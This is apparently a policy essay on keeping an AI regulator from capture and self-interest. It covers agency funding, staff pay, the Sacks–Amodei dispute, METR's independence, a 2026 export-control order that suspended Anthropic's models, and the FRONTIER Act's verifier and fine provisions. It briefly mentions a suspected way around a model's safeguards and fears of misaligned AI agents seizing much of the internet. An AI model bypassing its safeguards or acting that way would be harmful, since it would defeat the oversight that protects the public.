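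**Separating promotion from regulation.** After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety, with modest results. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, but this did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes more than twenty years later. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan found that American regulators with other jobs scored worse on government performance ratings than those that only regulate, but he warned that splitting them can destroy useful coordination.

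The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. Moving it out of the department would remove one conflict of interest, but a small standalone agency that dealt only with AI companies would have little contact with anyone else. CAISI might work better inside a body that already regulates other dangerous industries.

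**Stable funding.** An agency that must ask the legislature for its budget every year can lose it after annoying a company with allies there. Charging companies fees avoids this, but it makes the agency depend on the companies it regulates. Washington Mutual, a large American savings bank, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Senate investigators later found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years without forcing it to fix them. The bank collapsed in 2008. If six developers funded an AI agency equally, each would supply about 17 percent of its budget.

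The bank could also have switched regulators and taken its fees with it, so an AI company should owe the fee whatever licence it holds. The regulator should not promise in return how quickly it will complete reviews. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees in exchange for review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the analysis. Setting the fee by a statutory formula would help protect an AI regulator from the companies, but it would also remove a check on the regulator, which matters if the regulator is pursuing its own interests.

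**Competitive pay.** Higher pay gives officials more to lose if dismissed, and it attracts better applicants. When Mexico's government recruited community workers, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) randomly assigned some places to advertise a salary of 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. The higher salary drew more able applicants who were no less public-spirited.

Mexican salaries are far below those of AI researchers, whom some labs pay millions. Barnes, who runs METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it has to compete directly with the labs for staff because their safety arguments have become so technical. METR still can't hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, so money is evidently not the only constraint. A hundred specialists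 at $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget. Although that is a lot for a government, the companies that would pay the fee could easily afford it.

The prospect of a job in industry influences how officials behave, and so do limits on taking one. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied federal staff who face tighter limits on changing jobs once their salary passes a threshold. In the agencies with the most power over well-paying industries, nearly a third of regulators kept their pay just below the threshold, giving up about 5 percent of what they could have earned.

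Cooling-off periods also deter recruits. A researcher who can't return to a lab for two years may never join the agency, because AI changes fast enough for her knowledge to become outdated in that time. The agency could pay her during the ban. If 20 people left each year and each received $300,000 a year for two years, the agency would be paying 40 people at a time, at a cost of $12 million a year, which is more than CAISI's budget. A narrower rule, covering only the companies whose models she had judged, would cost less and still prevent the worst cases of officials favoring a company in return for a job.

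Publishing comments on proposed rules is cheap but probably does little by itself to prevent capture. Love, whose work Tran and colleagues review, analysed 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Wagner's study of pollution rules suggests that a record of what happens before the comment period would be more useful. An AI agency could log every meeting and message about a draft standard and publish the log with the draft.

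Formal rulemaking slows the regulator down. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) warns that it has become so burdensome that American agencies avoid updating their rules or fall back on informal guidance, which is less open. A test for biological risk might need changing every few months. The agency could let changes take effect at once and take comments afterwards, and keep dangerous details in a sealed annex.

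Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and be able to sue when the regulator doesn't. This raises the chance that someone exposes an official who stays silent. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes capture as a natural result of too little public involvement, which tripartism would increase.

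Some of the best evidence comes from American coal mines, where miners' representatives can accompany safety inspectors. Alison Morantz (2013) found that unionised mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries, and fewer deaths, than comparable non-union mines. Unions do many other things, so watching the inspectors can explain only part of the difference.

Companies could capture the public interest group too, or the group could be unreasonable. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete to take over its role. In AI, most organisations with the expertise share a few donors and a similar outlook, so it would be a mistake to appoint only them. Giving consumers and start-ups a seat each would be worth the extra disagreement, because start-ups have the strongest reason to notice a safety rule that mainly keeps them out of the market. Groups also need money to take part.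 California already makes utilities pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to decisions on electricity prices.

### Sacks against Amodei

Since at least October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. That month he described its strategy as "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked the idea of a FINRA for AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would queue for tests while China pulled ahead.

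On 13 September, the day after Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, Sacks told him to go ahead. In the post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without permission, a suspension of antitrust law, or an approval process that replaces product liability. He argued that they already have selfish reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge lawsuits. If they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he wrote, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

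His strongest argument is about barriers to entry. Suppose hosting evaluators, commissioning audits and writing reports costs $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.1 percent for one with $20 billion. Stigler would have expected the larger company to support the rule. Erick Erickson, in a Townhall column that he says Claude wrote almost entirely, adds that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that a federal approval process could stop them from closing the gap. The revenue thresholds in the state laws should spare small companies these costs, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute this. They may be right, because a large customer can demand the same audit from a small supplier even if the law doesn't require it.

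Amodei's best reply is that the danger he describes would remain if Anthropic slowed down and other companies didn't. He worried in his essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and strict rules would have protected its lead. Anthropic has since delayed a training run without waiting for a law, which is what Sacks asked for. It also says that complying with federal rules should bring no immunity from lawsuits, so the charge that it wants regulation to replace product liability doesn't fit its own proposal.

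Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the two men disagree at the first step. If Amodei is right about the danger, costly rules could serve the public even if they also helped Anthropic. If the danger is as exaggerated as Sacks thinks, the same rules would mostly reduce competition. The charge fails at the next step, at least for now, because Congress has passed nothing, so no federal policy has moved towards Anthropic's interest. Evidence of motive can't substitute for evidence of such a shift, since a company can profit from a good law, and Sacks's own profession profits when start-ups face few rules. His accusation is a prediction, like Olney's letter. A legislator could test it by checking a bill for the features he predicts, such as an approval queue with no deadline, costs that are no lower for smaller companies, or a shield against lawsuits.

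His charge that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" is easier to check and partly true. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR bans donations from AI companies and their employees, but the ban doesn't mention investors. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations among its funding sources, and that fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's heavy use of free computing from the labs is in tension with that standard.

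None of this shows that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. It publicly criticised Anthropic's staff survey and the evidence for Anthropic's claim about automated research, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do. But a donor who holds Anthropic shares gains if METR is lenient with Anthropic and harsh with OpenAI, and readers can't rule out a subtle bias by reading one set of reviews. A second evaluator with different donors could repeat a sample of METR's work at both companies and compare the results. METR could also extend its ban to donations from large shareholders in the labs, though this would lose it some funding. At the least, it could list its donors' holdings in each review, which would cost almost nothing.

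## Limiting the regulator's own interests

Even if every remedy against capture works, the agency could still set a pass mark that is bad for the public. Alder's lobbyists may fail, its jobs may attract nobody at the agency, and a formula may set the fees, but officials still have careers and reputations to protect, and the president or minister above them may have different aims.

### Budgets, interesting work and reputation

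The best-known theory of officials' self-interest is in the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumes that the head of a bureau wants the largest budget she can get, and that the legislature knows how much it values the bureau's work but not what the work costs. As Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau therefore picks the largest output it can produce for slightly less than that output is worth to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

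Suppose a testing agency can evaluate a model for $12 million. The first evaluation each year is worth $19.5 million to Congress, and each further one is worth $1 million less than the one before. Congress would do best to buy eight, which are worth $128 million and cost $96 million. The agency asks for 16, which are worth $192 million and cost $192 million. If Congress agrees, the agency spends all the money on real evaluations, but half of them are worth less than they cost, and Congress ends up no better off than if the agency did not exist.

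*The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer 2013) reports that this result bothered Niskanen because a bureau like this does too much but wastes nothing. In 1975 he changed the model so that officials also want slack, the gap between their budget and the minimum cost of the work. Civil service rules stop them from keeping the slack as personal income, so they use it to make their working lives easier and hide it from the legislature, which might otherwise cut next year's budget. If the testing agency cared only about slack, it would run eight evaluations, charge $128 million for them and waste $32 million of it.

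The evidence that officials try to maximize their budgets is weak. Weimer calls the record mixed, and Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, reports that most tests found the model had limited validity. Julie Dolan, in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), found that senior federal officials tended to want less government spending than the public did, even in their own departments' policy areas, though some may have given the answer that sounded responsible. Budget growth also does little to raise officials' salaries. The commentary in Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy* accepts this, but argues that intrusive rules increase what officials can later earn by helping companies cope with those rules.

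For now, there is little reason to worry about a bloated AI regulator. Ball points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, has lacked the money to enforce them properly and relies on outdated computer systems, even though both parties support its work.

In 1991 the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy proposed a rival theory, that senior officials gain little from a bigger budget. They prefer interesting work close to ministers, so they reshape their departments to keep that work and hand the routine jobs to others. This would explain why British officials accepted spending cuts and the transfer of much of their work to separate agencies after 1988. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, checked this against interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials. They concluded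 that politicians had driven the change, that some officials liked managing, and that the reform left senior officials with more management to do. Officials may flatter themselves in interviews, but Dunleavy had inferred their preferences without asking them. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), Dunleavy gives a looser account in which motives vary with the kind of agency, so some top officials may oversupply, as in defence, while others create queues or cut too much, as in welfare.

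Dunleavy's idea seems more useful than Niskanen's for an AI agency that hires researchers. Researchers would find it more exciting to write a paper on a new dangerous ability they discovered in a model than to re-check a random fifth of other evaluators' findings, so a statute should fix the number of re-checks and require the agency to publish how many it did.

Daniel Carpenter explains agencies' behavior by their desire to protect their reputations. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define a reputation as a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by many audiences. Carpenter's main case is the FDA. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in other countries. President Kennedy gave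 her an award, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962. A reputation like that helps an agency because companies obey it quickly and legislators defend its budget, but it also means the agency has a great deal to lose if it approves a dangerous drug.

### Visible and invisible mistakes

When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, and lawsuits and hearings follow. The families of people who die because the agency held back a drug rarely know that it would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find one case in its history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.

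An AI agency could have the same problem. Suppose it reviews the filters on 100 models a year and has to choose how many successful attacks per 1,000 attempts it will allow. A harmful model that it approves does $1 billion of damage on average. A safe model that it refuses costs the public $50 million in delay.

| Successes allowed in 1,000 | Harmful models approved a year | Safe models refused a year | Damage | Cost of refusals | Total |
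|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | $100 million | $1,500 million | $1,600 million |
| 3 | 0.2 | 12 | $200 million | $600 million | $800 million |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | $500 million | $200 million | $700 million |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | $2,000 million | $50 million | $2,050 million |

An agency that counts the cost of both damage and refusals allows five successes. An agency that counts only damage, the visible mistake, allows one, which costs the public $900 million more a year. Even if the agency counted a tenth of the cost of refusals, it would still allow only one, because the cost it counted would be $250 million, compared with $260 million for the alternative.

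Peltzman gave the classic evidence for this bias in 1973. He found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and he estimated that the law did patients more harm than good. Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that other countries also saw one. Some of the missing drugs would not have helped patients anyway. After scientists reviewed about 3,400 older products, the FDA judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

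Tomas Philipson and three colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews that drug companies began paying for in 1992 saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took at most 56,000. But that upper limit excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale, and Carpenter found that approvals made just before a deadline led to more safety problems. The drug evidence is therefore stronger on the direction of the bias than on its size.

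The bias toward refusal also shrinks when the people a refusal hurts know who they are. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency moved to speed up access to experimental drugs. After an approval, the bias can reverse. After the painkiller Vioxx came off the market in 2004, David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told senators that the division that had approved a drug was typically the greatest obstacle to dealing with its dangers. So the people who re-check Alder's filter shouldn't work for the people who approved it.

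### Does catastrophic risk change the balance?

In the table, the strictest of the four pass marks is best for both the public and the agency once a harmful approval costs more than $9 billion on average. A serious engineered pandemic would cost far more, so for dangers of this size an agency that fears only visible mistakes may choose roughly the right pass mark.

I would not rely on it, though, because blame has a ceiling.

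An official can lose her job over a $1 billion disaster, but her penalty for a $1 trillion disaster can't be a thousand times greater. The disaster also probably won't happen during her term. If it has a one in 200 chance each year and she serves for five years, the chance is about 2.5 percent. Meanwhile, the companies she refuses will complain every week. For the rarest and worst dangers, a wrong refusal may therefore be more visible than a wrong approval, and fear of blame could push her towards approving.

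Refusals are easier to see in AI than in medicine if they come after release, because customers notice within minutes when a model stops working. A refusal before release is harder to see, as with a drug that patients have never heard of. Refusals can also add to the danger, since the people who defend power grids and hospitals use the same models to find flaws in their systems. An agency should probably keep a very strict pass mark for the few dangers that could kill thousands, and for everything else count both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as mistakes.

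### Control by the executive

An agency with a perfectly balanced pass mark can still fail if a president can overrule it in private. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, the American testing body. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also set out a new mission for it. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The new center, CAISI, would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's main contact in government and act as its advocate, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

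The center went on testing, and in May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). But it lost two directors between April and July and then stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress asked why. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently had the center's staff report informally to one of its own offices, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Critics fear the White House will mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement leaves no record of what the White House asked for.

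The same administration can act very fast. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order not to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from everyone else at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

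According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the technique was narrow and exposed only flaws that other public models could also find, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a stake in the matter, but the public could not compare its account with the government's because the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) had to infer the legal basis from press reports.

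The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown did think the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support to the department's fears.

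On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, according to Lutnick's letter, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short. These duties are sensible, but Congress had enacted none of them, and no other company owed them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without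 an order.

If the danger was real, 18 days of caution was a good result, and no existing statute would have produced it as quickly. But outsiders could not rule out that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In February it had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of its three actions against the company. The ruling did not concern the June order, but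 a company that has just been through the first dispute has good reason to settle the second quietly.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) borrows the term "presidential regulation" from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. The argument for it is that voters can remove a president but not an agency's director. That is an advantage, but voters can only judge decisions they know about.

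### Safeguards, and how companies can use them to delay

Safeguards against an arbitrary regulator take time, and Alder earns money while the regulator waits. Suppose a model stays at the frontier for 90 days. If Alder gets 21 days to reply to a proposed order, a court takes 30 days to hear the case and an appeal takes another 60, the order takes effect after 111 days, when the model is no longer at the frontier. The regulator should therefore be able to take the model off the market with a short emergency order, and most of the procedure should follow while that order is in force.

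Publishing test methods and results lets outsiders see whether an agency treats companies alike, but it also lets Alder train its filter to the test and dispute every detail of the method. The agency can publish the method, the pass mark and the results while keeping the questions secret. It should also publish an estimate of the benefits lost through each refusal, since otherwise nobody will count them. If a similar model goes on sale elsewhere and does no harm, that is some evidence that the refusal was unnecessary.

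A deadline stops an agency from blocking an application by never deciding on it. But a company can exploit the deadline by submitting a huge, incomplete file and answering questions slowly until time runs out. The FDA deals with this by rejecting incomplete applications within 60 days. An AI agency could do the same within a week, and pause the deadline while waiting for a company's answers.

If an order expires, officials must justify it again to renew it. The FRONTIER Act would also put time limits on orders. The June order had no end date. But if an order lapses after 30 days, Alder's best strategy may be to withhold evidence until then, so a judge should be able to extend the order if the company has obstructed the review.

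The burden of proof matters for the same reason. Making the agency prove that a model is dangerous protects companies from officials who refuse approval out of caution, but Alder holds most of the evidence. Companies also know that the wording of the standard matters. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers, that set such a high standard for blocking a model that critics doubted it could ever be met. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. A fair rule would put the burden on the agency but let the court assume that any evidence a company refuses to hand over is unfavorable to that company.

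**Court review** worked in the February dispute, though the final ruling took six months. It did much less in June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned, so no court in that case decided whether the order was legal. The export control statute also exempts decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for striking down arbitrary decisions and one of the grounds on which Anthropic won in August. Congress could remove that exemption for AI models and let companies get a ruling on an order that has already ended, since the department could issue the same one again. Companies would then sue more often, which is tolerable if the orders stay in force during the lawsuits.

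Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within and also report to Congress, uncovered much of what the public knows about the FAA's dealings with Boeing and the gifts to oil rig inspectors. But Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025, and a federal judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them. Alder could also file a complaint against every official who ruled against it and ask the agency to suspend the rulings until the complaints were resolved. The inspector should therefore examine decisions after they are made and leave them in force meanwhile.

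A fixed term of perhaps five years would make it harder to remove a director for an unwelcome finding. Making the center a permanent body by law, as Representative Jay Obernolte wants to do according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, would also help. But a company facing a strict director can drag out its case until her term ends, and a bad director would stay in office for just as long. A small board with staggered terms would give a company less reason to delay. In the United States, a fixed term may also offer less protection than it appears to, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency at will.

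It is therefore hard for a regulator to be independent, accountable and quick at once. A director whom nobody can remove is independent and quick, but hard to correct. Court review and published reasons make her easier to correct, but slow her down. A White House office is quick and answers to an elected president, but isn't independent. Separating the finding from the decision would keep some of each quality. The testing body would publish what it found, apart from dangerous details, and a minister could overrule it only in writing. Britain has a similar rule for public spending. If a department's top official thinks she can't justify spending that a minister insists on, she can ask the minister for a written direction, which the government normally publishes. The minister can still get the spending through within a day, but has to take responsibility for it in writing.

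Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, are the riskiest safeguard. They make legislators review an agency that has outlived its purpose or abused its powers, but they also let a company that wants the agency gone get its way if Congress does nothing. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the federal programme that protected dangerous chemical plants from terrorists. One senator objected, the programme lapsed, and its inspectors lost the power to enter the plants. An AI law could put expiry dates on individual orders and technical rules, and leave the agency and its power to enter sites in place until Congress votes to remove them.

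## Testing a complete design: the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, combines a published framework, outside checks, fines and a power to stop a model in one American bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page document that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

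The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version. She had not released the new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This section therefore assesses the July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and most of the assessment would matter to anyone who reintroduces the bill.

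### Three sizes of developer

A developer's duties grow with its size, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The money is counted over the previous 36 months and includes that of affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
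| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing adequacy assessment |

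A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Suppose a start-up raises $20 billion, spends it on a very capable model and uses it only in its own laboratory. With $40 million in revenue, the start-up would need no framework and no audit. It would still have to report incidents, but nobody outside would check its precautions. Requiring companies to meet only one of the two tests would close this gap, but it would also bring in companies that sell a lot and spend little on AI, so the revenue threshold might have to rise.

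The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois law, including its rules on fees and financial interests and on how far a developer may limit the auditor's access to documents.

The IVO judges adequacy and has stronger access. It would continuously assess Alder's filter, monitoring, management and security, cover what Alder's staff do with unreleased models, and report at least every six months. Alder would have to give it unredacted records on request. Any confidentiality rules would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on what it saw. An IVO could subcontract part of the work, so a firm with no virologists could still assess a biology filter.

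### Whether anyone can check the standard

The IVO assesses whether a developer meets "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

This is a standard of adequacy, which the state laws lack, but two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions. Suppose they agree that Alder's model will bring $3 billion in benefits and that the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000, for an expected harm of $1 billion, and passes the model. The other puts it at one in 100, for an expected harm of $10 billion, and fails it. No existing test could show which is right.

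The standard is also too lenient in one important way, because it compares total benefits with total risk. On the first assessor's figures, a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk completely would be worth ten times its cost. But Alder's model already passes without the safeguard, so the standard gives the IVO no reason to insist on it. A very popular model could also carry more danger than an unpopular one and still pass.

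The bill addresses the first problem by leaving the measuring to the IVOs. To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every element of the plan adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, thinks this is the bill's main strength. He argues that licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law lets the rules change as models and best practices do. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers. The arrangement resembles Hadfield's regulatory market, except that the private bodies here can only assess and recommend.

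Flexibility could lead IVOs to apply different standards. Alder's IVO might accept five successes in 1,000 and Birch's IVO might accept fifty, each under an approved plan. Birch would then have official grounds to believe it was keeping an agreement that Alder thought it had broken. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and nothing in the text stops her from including a common pass mark to prevent this. However, the sponsors describe her rulemaking power as "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and a company could quote that in court to challenge a common pass mark.

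Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His members have an interest in delay, but he is right about this bill. Congress could keep the broad standard, add a duty to adopt any safeguard that reduces expected harm by more than it costs, and instruct the Under Secretary to publish pass marks for the few dangers that could kill thousands.

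### Who picks the verifier

The developer "shall retain" an IVO, so Alder would choose its own from the licensed IVOs. The table compares the bill with the four changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

| Change in Gujarat | The nearest thing in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random | The developer chooses any licensed IVO |
| A central pool paid a flat fee | No rule on fees for IVOs; the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding |
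| Colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings | The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce findings, but need not order any |
| Accurate auditors earned more | An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix |

The last row is well drafted. It punishes an IVO for missing a danger without paying it for finding one, much as Bova and colleagues recommend. But the Under Secretary would rarely discover that an IVO had missed something unless somebody repeated its work, which the bill doesn't require. She would also have to withdraw the licence, because the bill provides no lesser penalty for an IVO that made one bad mistake. If only three IVOs existed and one served two of the largest developers, she would have a strong incentive to conclude that it hadn't made the mistake.

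The bill's written rules on conflicts of interest are weaker for IVOs than for the yearly compliance auditor, even though the IVOs' check is more important. The ban on financial interests and on fees tied to results covers only the auditor. For IVOs, the bill requires the Under Secretary to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and leaves the rest to regulation. It doesn't limit how long an IVO may serve a client or stop a developer from dismissing one after a harsh report. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, told the same panel that his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

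The Under Secretary could fix some of this by setting a fee schedule and a minimum term. Random assignment would be hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the developer to retain an IVO, so Congress would have to add it to the statute.

A bigger risk is that the assessments never begin. The duty to retain an IVO starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. No very large developer would need an IVO before late August 2028, and an Under Secretary who disliked the scheme could delay the requirement indefinitely by finding no applicant good enough.

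### What happens after a bad report

Suppose Alder's IVO finds that Alder's filter lets through 40 attempts in 1,000. The IVO sends its report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time. This is better than the usual practice in AI evaluation because Alder can't quietly correct its framework and then show the government only the review of the corrected version. However, the bill doesn't stop the IVO from discussing a draft with Alder first.

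Alder then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about each recommended fix. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, Alder must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and this opinion, and must publish a redacted copy of the original report. Federal and state attorneys general can challenge redactions that seem too broad, and the Under Secretary decides. If the IVO later learns that its approval no longer holds, or that something Alder told the government has stopped being true, it must report this within seven days.

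The bill does not clearly require Alder to fix the filter. Alder must answer the recommendations, and it can be fined for a false answer or for not answering. But if it writes "we have decided not to tighten the filter", it has apparently met its duty. Two phrases suggest that a fix could be required: a mention of "corrective action obligations", and an instruction to the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The second phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing IVOs, so a court might decide that it applies only to them.

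An open refusal would still have consequences for Alder. Its directors, insurers and customers could read the IVO's report, and a victim's lawyer could cite it, since the bill gives developers no immunity from lawsuits. But the public would see only the first report. The bill doesn't require Alder to publish its answer, the IVO's opinion of that answer, or any later warning.

A better rule would make each recommendation binding after 30 days unless the Under Secretary waived it in writing. This would give a private body considerable power over a company's products, so Alder should be able to contest a recommendation. The Under Secretary's written reasons would then make a public official responsible for the decision.

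### Fines

A developer that violates its framework, skips an audit or refuses its IVO access can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. This is far tougher than the state laws, under which a continuing breach might count only once. A full year of non-compliance could cost up to $365 million, which is 22 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large, at about $1.67 billion, and 0.7 percent for a company earning $50 billion.

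The fine would often be too small to deter the largest companies. Suppose that breaking the promise and releasing a model 90 days early gains Alder $200 million, and Alder has a one-in-four chance of paying the fine. One violation would cost at most $90 million, or $22.5 million on average. To remove the incentive, the fine would have to reach about $8.9 million a day. A daily cap of $1 million or 0.02 percent of yearly revenue, whichever is higher, would allow fines of $10 million a day against a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue and keep the $1 million cap for smaller companies.

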